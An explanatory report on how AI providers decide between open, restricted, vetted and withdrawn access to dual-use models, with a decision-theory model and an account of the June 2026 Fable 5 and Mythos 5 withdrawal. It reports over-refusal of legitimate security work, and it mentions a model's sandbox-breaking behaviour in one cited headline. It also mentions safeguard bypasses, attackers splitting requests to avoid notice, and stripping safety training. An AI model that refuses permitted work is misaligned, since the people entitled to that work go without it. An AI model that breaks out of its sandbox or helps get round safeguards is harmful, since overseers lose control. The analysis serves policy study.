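# How AI providers choose between restricting and withdrawing access to powerful models

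## The options between open access and withdrawal

Some AI models can find flaws in software or help design proteins, which makes them useful to both honest people and criminals. The strongest of these models mostly run on servers controlled by the companies that make them, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company, called the provider, decides who may use the model and for what. Most models are available to anyone who accepts the terms. Access to the most capable models of 2026 varied more. Providers opened some to everyone, offered others in weakened form, limited some to approved customers, and in one case switched off two models for all customers three days after launch. These decisions are difficult because the provider often cannot tell a harmless user from a dangerous one.

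### One request from two people

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code." A maintainer might send it to find flaws to repair, while an intruder who has obtained the same code might send it to find a way to break in. Both the wording and the correct answer can be identical. The provider has the text, the attached files and an account, but cannot be sure from these which of the two is asking.

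A dual-use capability can be used both for protective or productive work and for serious harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, point to chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as cases that predate AI. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is an ordinary research question, but it is also one small step towards altering a virus so that the immune system misses it. The harm depends on who asks and why, and a user's stated reason is little help because an attacker can invent one.

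Interpreting prompts by their meaning rather than their keywords gives only limited help in telling defenders from attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that a prompt's overall meaning predicts fairly well whether a model will refuse it (a score of 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while keywords predict refusal barely better than guessing (0.572). Models seem to refuse prompts that resemble attacks, and defenders' prompts often do because defenders study attacks.

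*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can refuse risky cybersecurity requests without also refusing safe ones. For each of 430 known vulnerabilities, ten models were asked to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Explanations counted as safe and exploits as risky, while proofs of concept were classed as one or the other depending on how much they would help an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The three downloadable models rarely refused anything, and succeeded on 59–64% of the risky tasks that could be scored. No model in the test was both useful and careful, though the percentages depend on the benchmark's mix of tasks and are a poor guide to a provider's daily traffic.

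Real defenders have had the same problem. In July 2026, internal OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models blocked the material, so the team ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) explains that an incident responder and an attacker can submit the same attack code, and a filter that evaluates only the code cannot tell them apart.

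### Six things a provider can do

If the provider can't tell the two users apart from the text, it has to choose how much to offer both, or find another way to distinguish them. Its options, from most open to most closed, are roughly these.

1. Open access with safeguards: anyone may use the model, but the provider trains it to refuse plainly malicious requests and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.
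2. A reduced public version: everyone gets the model without its full strength in dangerous areas. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer requests that its filters linked to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.
3. Access for vetted users: the provider checks applicants and gives the approved ones more, as in April 2026, when OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer refusals, to selected security firms and researchers.
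4. Regulated access: a body outside the provider sets the eligibility rules or approvals, or shares in setting them. A US executive order of June 2026 gives a mild example, a voluntary preview in which, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government sees models above a classified threshold before any other partner.
5. Withholding: the provider finishes a model and does not release it to outside users, as OpenAI did for a time with the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, which it feared would write convincing fake news.
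6. Withdrawal: the provider ends all outside access to a model already in use, as Anthropic did on 12 June 2026 with Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.

A restriction is any measure that keeps a model in service but limits who may use it or what it will do. Providers usually combine options. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, with filters on for the public and partly off for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Access can also widen over time. In April, Anthropic gave the first model of this class only to selected defenders, through a programme named Project Glasswing. It opened access to the public two months later, once it judged its filters strong enough.

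Each step down the list puts someone at a disadvantage. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" because a measure that keeps a capability from bad actors almost always hinders some good ones. They think such measures are most justified when the possible harm is especially large, when punishing misuse or limiting its damage afterwards would not work well enough, and when the restriction can be narrow. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff with Fable 5. Its filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company's head of research products, Dianne Penn, told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests would probably be blocked at first. Unlike withholding a model, withdrawing one also disrupts people who have already built their work on it.

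### Why a host can change its mind

Most of the options on the list require the model to stay on the provider's machines. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers publish that file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. The later options on the list are unavailable for these open-weight models.

According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a provider that hosts its model can still monitor use, cap the number of requests, cut off a user, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards or retire the model after release. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model, for less than $200 of computing. Kembery,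 Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, observe that one careless release creates a risk in every country for an indefinite time.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, describes an attempt to publish only the harmless part of a model. Microsoft researchers were worried about the offensive output of their chatbot, DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then had either a chatbot that could not produce text or, if they found substitute code online, a fully working one. Shevlane thinks this kind of attempt fails in general, because practical know-how has many applications and no amount of it lets the recipient do only the good ones.

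Hosting a model gives its provider only partial control. Withdrawing access stops further requests, but users keep the answers they have saved and their knowledge of any flaws they have found. Saved answers can also be used to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation, and Anthropic reports large-scale attempts at it. Dependence on a host can also disrupt legitimate users' work. Hugging Face's team was able to keep working by using a local copy, though an attacker could have used the same copy with equally few restrictions.

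### Structured access, from theory to habit

The options in the middle of the list go back to Shevlane's chapter. In 2022, AI developers were mostly debating which code and models to publish and which to keep private. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, and that a developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving away the information. Shevlane called this structured access.

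Restricted access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and within what limits. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls, which is why hosting matters so much. Use controls can be built into the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. A reduced public version relies mainly on software, while a vetted tier relies mainly on procedure.

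Shevlane's main early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted and offered to approved users. OpenAI generally allowed some uses, prohibited others and judged the rest case by case. GPT-2 did not qualify because its smaller versions were less capable for all uses, beneficial and harmful, and anyone who had downloaded one could modify it.

One objection is that these options give power to developers, who also have something to sell. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, just as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. Regulated access developed from this idea, and Toh and Jain now propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body define the tiers. By the summer of 2026, developers' power over access was visible in practice. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent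 two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted model, and more than 200 companies and governments had obtained it.

Axios described the leading laboratories as "converging" on selective access, and the trend continued for the rest of the year. OpenAI began its vetting programme as a pilot in February. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In November it launched another specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, available through a vetted programme called Daybreak. That month Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to applicants who pass one of two verification programmes, for security work or the life sciences. Vetting had also spread to less powerful models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models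 whose advanced cyber abilities security teams must apply to use.

The tiers were also becoming finer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version. It also reports that business customers outside the security programme can use Mythos 5.2 without vetting, but only inside a product that scans code for flaws. Allowing one use of the model without giving access to the model itself is very close to what Shevlane had in mind. By late 2026, both companies normally offered a public version alongside a vetted one, at least for cybersecurity.

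### Three unknowns

Vetting users before giving them access resolves only part of a provider's uncertainty about them. OpenAI wrote in April that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. Its help page says that reviewers weigh an applicant's identity, intended use and risk. A provider starts out uncertain about all three and needs different evidence to assess each.

One basis for restricting access is the user's identity. Documents can partly establish this, and Wybitul puts the cost of a standard identity check at under $2 per user. But a user's identity is weak evidence of their purpose. A licensed professional may intend harm, and a student with no credentials may be trying to fix a software library that thousands of programs depend on.

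A user's intent is harder to establish because no document records it. The provider has to infer it from evidence such as whether a system's owner has authorised the user to test it, or the pattern across many requests. A patient attacker can obscure even this evidence by splitting a harmful question into many that look innocent.

The remaining unknown is how much harm the model makes possible, which would be uncertain even if the provider knew every user's intentions. The relevant measure is uplift, Anthropic's term for help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from another source, such as a search engine. Developers do not automatically know how much uplift their own models provide. Anthropic never trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet they did this better than sophisticated models built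 for protein tasks. The skill that makes the models valuable for gene therapy also makes them worrying.

Saebo and colleagues show how much the harm can vary between requests that look alike. They gave models a proof of concept and asked for a working exploit. When the proof of concept was already close to an attack, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. When the proof of concept was one grade further from an attack, it raised the model's successes only from 14 to 17 out of 24. Even specialists find this grading hard. Pairs of the three security experts who labelled the requests disagreed nearly one time in five about whether a request was safe or risky, even though they had detailed guidelines and didn't have to guess a stranger's motives.

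### Choice and legal order

A provider's decision under uncertainty reveals its own judgement only if it was free to decide otherwise. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 after the model triggered the company's safety protocols. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company released it anyway about a month later. OpenAI made both decisions itself, so they offer some evidence of how it weighed harm against benefit.

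Anthropic's withdrawal in June was different because it followed a government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that an export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone in order to comply, and said that it disagreed with the order. The government had imposed an eligibility rule, a form of regulated access, which led to a withdrawal. The episode therefore does not show that Anthropic itself judged the models to do more harm than good.

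Many cases fall between a company's free choice and a government order. The preview in the executive order is voluntary, and Anthropic said at launch that it would widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". A company may agree to such arrangements because it thinks they are wise or because it expects an order if it declines, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

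## A basic model of when to open, restrict or withdraw

A provider that is free to choose has to weigh how much each option helps honest users against how much it helps attackers. Working through numbers, even invented ones, shows which facts would change the decision. The model below reduces the options to three: open access, restriction and withdrawal. It is an original illustration based on standard decision theory, not a description of how Anthropic or OpenAI decides.

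### The value of each option

Suppose that N people want to use a model and that a share m of them are malicious. Giving a legitimate user access produces a benefit b on average, and giving a malicious user access causes an expected harm h. The value of h averages over many malicious users who achieve nothing and a few who might do enormous damage. Both b and h include effects on everyone, so a company that considered only its own revenue and possible fines would use different values. h includes only the harm beyond what attackers could do without the model, so it is smaller if they have a good substitute.

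Open access lets everyone in and is worth

N[(1 − m)b − mh].

Restriction puts a screen in front of the model, such as an identity check or a content filter. The screen lets through a share s of legitimate users (the pass rate) and a share e of malicious ones (the leak rate), and it costs c per user to run. Restriction is therefore worth

N[(1 − m)sb − meh − c].

Withdrawal stops both the benefit and the harm. Its value is −K, where K is the loss caused by the shutdown itself, such as customers' interrupted work. For a model that nobody outside the company has used yet, K is close to zero.

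It helps to set c and K to zero at first, and to combine m, b and h into a single number, the risk ratio:

R = mh / ((1 − m)b).

This is the expected harm from malicious users divided by the expected benefit from legitimate ones, under open access. At R = 2, open access would do twice as much harm as good. Dividing the value of each option by N(1 − m)b, the total benefit under open access, leaves much simpler expressions:

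- Open access is worth 1 − R.
- Restriction is worth s − eR.
- Withdrawal is worth 0.

Open access is better than restriction when 1 − R > s − eR, which rearranges to R < (1 − s)/(1 − e). Restriction is better than withdrawal when s − eR > 0, or R < s/e. If the screen lets through honest users more often than malicious ones (s > e), the first threshold is below 1 and the second is above 1. Open access is then best when R is below (1 − s)/(1 − e), restriction when R is between the two thresholds, and withdrawal when R is above s/e.

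The thresholds can be understood by thinking of the screen as sorting users into those who pass and those who are refused. When R is very low, even the refused users would do more good than harm as a group, so there is no point in refusing them. When R is very high, even the users who pass would do more harm than good. Restriction is worthwhile only when the users who pass would do more good than harm and the refused users would not.

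If s = e, the provider learns nothing from the screen. Both thresholds equal 1 and the middle band disappears, because the screen makes the service smaller without making the remaining users any safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) says developers who cannot give different users different access face "an all-or-nothing choice". The table shows how quickly the band narrows as screens get worse.

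| Screen | s | e | Open access is best if R is below | Withdrawal is best if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no leaks | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | never |
| Fairly good | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Leaky | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Weak | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| Uninformative | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The weak screen has the error rates of OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that the classifier had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. A user screen that poor would justify restriction only if harm and benefit were already fairly close. The strict screen resembles the most cautious models that Saebo and colleagues tested, which refused every risky request and many safe ones. With no leaks, there is never a reason to withdraw, but a perfect benchmark score does not prove that the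 leak rate is zero in use.

Doctors have used the same mathematics for decades. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis can leave the patient untreated, order a test, or start treatment without one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard method, which gives one probability of disease below which testing is pointless and another above which the doctor should treat without testing. Replacing "ill" with "malicious" and "treat" with "refuse" turns the method's formulas into the two thresholds above. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test is useful only if its result could change the decision.

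The closest earlier model in AI policy is Anderljung and Hazell's formula for their Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies a "Value Ratio", essentially R, by a "Targetedness Ratio", which compares how often a measure catches misuse with how often it catches legitimate use. If every block is complete, the product is above 1 exactly when R is above the lower threshold. A provider can therefore use the formula to decide when to restrict a model, but it has no separate threshold for withdrawing one.

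### The costs of checking and of shutting down

Checking users takes money and time, which makes restriction less attractive relative to both opening and withdrawing. Let k be the checking cost as a share of the average benefit, c/((1 − m)b). The lower threshold rises to (1 − s + k)/(1 − e) and the upper one falls to (s − k)/e. They meet when k equals s − e, and above that value the provider should never use the screen. For a fairly good screen and a benefit of $200 per user, the limit is about $140 per user. Wybitul priced an identity check at under $2, far below this, though it would probably let through more than a fifth of determined attackers. A specialist's review of each applicant's work might well cost more than the limit. De Rooij and colleagues make the same exception for expensive or harmful medical tests, which can be the wrong choice even when the probability of disease lies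 between the thresholds.

The cost of shutting down, K, by contrast, raises the level of risk at which withdrawal becomes the best option, because the provider must compare the losses from keeping the model in service with the losses from withdrawing it. K does not affect the choice between open access and restriction, since neither involves a shutdown. A provider whose customers depend heavily on a model may therefore be right to keep it running at a level of risk that would have justified withholding it before launch.

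### A million users and ten attackers

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are attackers. Each legitimate user gains $200 from access, and each attacker who gets access causes an expected $50 million of harm. Checking users and shutting down the model cost nothing.

Under open access, legitimate users gain almost $200 million and attackers cause $500 million of harm, a net loss of about $300 million. With a screen that admits 90% of legitimate users and 20% of malicious ones, the benefit falls to $180 million and the harm to $100 million, a net gain of $80 million. Withdrawal is worth zero, so restriction is the best option. The thresholds give the same answer, since R is 2.5 and restriction is best when R is between 0.125 and 4.5.

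If the screen instead lets half of the attackers through, the harm rises to $250 million and restriction is worth −$70 million, so the provider should withdraw the model unless the shutdown itself would cost more than $70 million. The two options break even at a leak rate of 36%. The pass rate has more room for error. With the leak rate at 20%, the screen could turn away almost half of the legitimate users before withdrawal became the better choice.

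With the original screen, restriction stays best for up to 18 attackers. Open access would be best only if the provider expected fewer than one malicious user in two million. This standard is so demanding entirely because of the assumption that one attacker's harm cancels out the good done by 250,000 ordinary users. For a model that helps people write letters, h would be tiny and open access would be best by the same arithmetic.

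### When the size of the harm is unknown

A provider is more likely to have a range of estimates for h than a measured value such as $50 million. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when the range is narrow enough. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having anywhere in that range. In the worked example, restriction is better than withdrawal as long as h is below $90 million. If every plausible estimate falls on the same side of that figure, the provider can choose between the two without a more precise estimate.

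Suppose instead that h is $5 million with probability 0.99 and $5 billion with probability 0.01. The break-even point now lies between these two values, so the provider needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The table gives the value of each option in millions of dollars. Regret is the difference between an option's value and that of the best option in the same case.

| Option | Mild case (99%) | Severe case (1%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
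|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | +150 | −49,800 | −350 | 49,800 |
| Restriction | +170 | −9,820 | +70 | 9,820 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 170 |

Restriction is better than open access in both cases, so only restriction and withdrawal remain. The choice between them depends on the rule.

Under the **expected value** rule, the provider multiplies the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total, which here is restriction, at about +$70 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this approach the orthodox one, though philosophers usually state it in terms of utility, meaning how much the outcomes matter to the person choosing, rather than dollars. The main theoretical support for the approach is a family of proofs. As *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*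 (2022) explains, they show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable axioms must act as if maximising expected utility.

The rule's weakness is that it needs a probability. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) accepts that the rule may be compelling when the decision maker has a credible one. But if the probability of the severe case rises from 1% to just above 1.7%, the expected value of restriction becomes negative and the provider should withdraw. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance of a kind of disaster that has not happened yet. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could put the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

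People also resist the results. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculations put the threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis at a 2–3% probability of disease, while most doctors said they would wait for 20–50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to a death their treatment causes than to one they fail to prevent. The basic model counts harm caused and harm not prevented equally, but a provider might likewise feel more responsible for an attack that used its AI model than for a flaw that defenders could not repair without access to it.

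Under **maximin**, the provider compares only the worst outcomes and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, restriction loses $9.8 billion and withdrawal loses nothing, so the provider withdraws. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of this rule, which he thought suitable only in special circumstances. In Sunstein's summary, the rule is plausible when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

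Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the classic objection to maximin. Someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the person must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash may be. Similarly, a provider following maximin would withdraw the model if h could possibly exceed $90 million, even if the severe case had a probability of one in a billion. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", and that a decision maker who follows it can end up ignoring trial data altogether.

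Harsanyi's example is somewhat unfair, because airlines know roughly how often planes crash, and Rawls had in mind choices without such figures. The more serious objection for AI is that Rawls requires the chooser to have little to gain from taking the risk, and Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the provider would lose by avoiding it. In this section's example, withdrawal gives up at most $170 million to avoid a possible loss of $9.8 billion, which is a reasonable argument for caution. The argument would be weaker if the model were saving many lives, or if withdrawal had a worst case of its own because attackers could switch to a substitute and defenders could not.

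Under **minimax regret**, the provider chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret from withdrawing is $170 million, which occurs if the model turns out to be only mildly dangerous. The largest regret from restricting is $9.8 billion, which occurs if the model turns out to be severely dangerous, so the provider again withdraws.

Minimax regret and maximin agree here only because the severe case is so extreme. If h in the severe case were $150 million, restriction could lose at most $120 million, less than the $170 million that withdrawal might forgo. A provider following minimax regret would then restrict the model, while one following maximin would still withdraw it. The main attraction of minimax regret is that it accounts for the benefits an overcautious provider gives up as well as the harm a careless one allows.

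The standard objection to minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the provider in the $150 million example could also run an emergency programme of software repairs, which would be worth $100 million in the severe case and lose $300 million in the mild one. The programme's largest regret is $470 million, so the provider would not choose it. But adding it raises the regret of restriction in the severe case from $120 million to $220 million, and the provider switches to withdrawal. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* notes that, in pairwise comparisons, the rule can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that independence from unchosen options is not a virtue in itself, and that when minimax regret gives a single answer, no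 other option is at least as good in every case and better in some.

The provider may also be able to admit some users and not others. The economist Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a planner choosing between two treatments should, where possible, split people between them to limit the damage from either mistake. Applied to the original example, his formula would have the provider admit about 1.7% of users, or 17,000 people, to the restricted service. This would reduce the largest regret only from $170 million to $167 million. A limited release may also reveal how dangerous the model is, which is probably a better reason for it.

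Expected value seems the best starting point for a provider that can defend its probability estimates. If it cannot, minimax regret is easier to justify than maximin, because maximin gives no weight to the benefits lost by withdrawing access.

### Failures that come together

The leak rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether attackers succeed independently or together. In the worked example, a leak rate of 20% means that two of the ten attackers get in on average. If each has to beat the screen separately, the chance that all ten succeed is about one in ten million. But they may share a universal bypass, a trick that defeats the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a bypass exists, and that all ten get in if it does and none if it doesn't. The average is still two attackers and the expected value is still +$80 million, but the provider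 now has a 20% chance of losing $320 million.

Correlated failure can also lower the expected value itself. If the same few specialists have to respond to ten attacks at once, each attack may do more damage. If the damage per attack doubled, the expected harm would rise from $100 million to $200 million, and restriction would be worth −$20 million. Withdrawal would then be better, even though the average leak rate was the same.

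While a bypass circulates, the leak rate is effectively 100%. The screen turns away honest users and stops no attackers, so restriction is worse than open access. How much this matters depends on how quickly the provider repairs the flaw. A screen that normally leaks 10% would reach the break-even average of 36% over a year if bypasses worked for about 15 weeks. This assumes that attackers arrive at a steady rate, which is optimistic, since news of a working bypass would attract more of them.

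### Adaptive attackers and guessed numbers

Attackers also adapt to the screen. Anderljung and Hazell note that measures of this kind often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras work less well when drivers know where they are. A leak rate measured on last year's attackers may therefore be too low for this year's. If refused applicants can reapply under new names, with the same chance each time, three attempts also raise the leak rate from 20% to 49%. Almost all honest users eventually pass by reapplying too, but restriction is still worth about −$44 million.

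Using a single leak rate also assumes that all attackers are equally dangerous. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that safeguards on downloadable models can deter opportunistic users even though sophisticated ones remove them. Suppose a hosted model's screen stops eight amateurs and misses two experts, and the experts account for $400 million of the $500 million in possible harm. The leak rate is still 20%, but restriction is now worth −$220 million. The provider should therefore measure the shares of harm and of legitimate benefit that get through. A filter that refuses 10% of honest users does more damage if most of the people it refuses are security defenders.

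Testing can reduce uncertainty about leaks, but it takes many tests when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If harmful failures occur once in 100 attempts, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before approving the release. If they occur once in 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which is beyond existing practice.

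The number of malicious users is harder to estimate, because successful ones try not to be noticed. Estimates of harm are not much more reliable. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build a more detailed model that multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their own figures for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of restricting access as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

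## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it was close to the position of a provider whose screening cannot distinguish between users, and which therefore has to serve everybody or nobody. The models came back in stages, and the order is useful evidence of why a narrower restriction had been ruled out.

### From launch to restoration

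Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on 11 June during an unrelated call with White House officials. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other laboratories' models worried him too.

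According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

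Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Anthropic's own timeline and a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June contradict reports on some websites that the models returned that day. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties mention the model's "continued unavailability".

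On 26 June, the government let Anthropic begin restoring access, starting with Mythos 5 for over 100 US organisations, including federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that by then it had trained a stronger filter against the technique Amazon reported. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that current legal provisions for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening.

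### Nationality and location

US export controls cover some transfers inside the country as well as what companies send abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. So a company may need a licence to give controlled technology to a French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa, but not to one with a green card.

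A provider can block a country by checking where a connection comes from, as Anthropic already did for China. But both of these engineers connect from Boston and hold French passports, so neither location nor citizenship distinguishes them. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

Anthropic often could not see who was using its models through a business customer. The customer's software sends requests through an API, an interface that lets programs communicate. These requests can come from internal tools, autonomous agents or any other system that passes on prompts, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A request from a bank's software might look the same to Anthropic whichever employee had typed it, and only the bank could find out that employee's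 nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to start working out which foreign nationals had access, directly or indirectly.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could have asked its customers to do this and individual users to send documents. But it had none, because Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters avoid the delay of public rulemaking, and that the Commerce Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip maker can respond by holding back its next shipment, but Anthropic was already serving hundreds of millions of people and would have broken the order each time it answered a foreign user. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that keeping the models available would have required licences covering all the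 foreign nationals affected.

### The thresholds with a legal ban

Two terms of the basic model change in this case. The ineligible users are foreign nationals, most of them harmless, and h is the harm to Anthropic from serving one of them illegally. Blocking foreign connections would have removed most of the ineligible users, but any test Anthropic could have run that evening on users inside the United States would have passed citizens and foreign nationals at about the same rate. The pass rate and leak rate were therefore equal, both thresholds were 1, and Anthropic could only serve all of its US users or none.

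Suppose that 5% of users in the United States were foreign nationals without permanent residency, and that each eligible user gained $200 from access. Serving everyone in the country would have been worthwhile only if serving each ineligible user cost less than $3,800 in penalties and other damage. A company facing possible criminal charges would be unlikely to assume a cost that low, or even to weigh the costs and benefits of breaking the order.

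A middle option existed in principle. A screen that was easy to run and blocked every foreign national would have been better than withdrawal, however few people it let through. Some customers, such as defence contractors, probably knew which of their employees were foreign nationals because other export rules already applied to them. Anthropic could have kept serving these customers, but it would have had to find them and agree on checks within a few hours, and they would have been a tiny share of its users.

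The first restoration fits this reading well. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June waived the licence for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic no longer needed to know anyone's nationality, only whether an account belonged to a listed organisation. This was easy to check because Anthropic had selected the users of Mythos 5 itself. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which would be strange if the government had based its decision only on how strong the safeguards were.

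However, being identifiable was not enough for Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners. Anthropic could identify them as easily as its American partners, but on 30 June it was still working with the government to restore their access. The approved organisations also operated and defended critical infrastructure, so the government had good reason to put them first. Fable 5 returned to the public without a nationality check because the government had dropped the rule that required one.

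### Other explanations for the shutdown

An alternative explanation is that Anthropic was being cautious about the law. The order's legal basis was doubtful, and a bolder company might have kept serving users in the United States while it fought the order in court. President Trump gave roughly this explanation in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), saying that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded quickly because of the "tremendous liability". Legal caution explains why Anthropic did not leave the models open, but the lack of a nationality check is also needed to explain why it cut off Americans, whom the order allowed it to serve.

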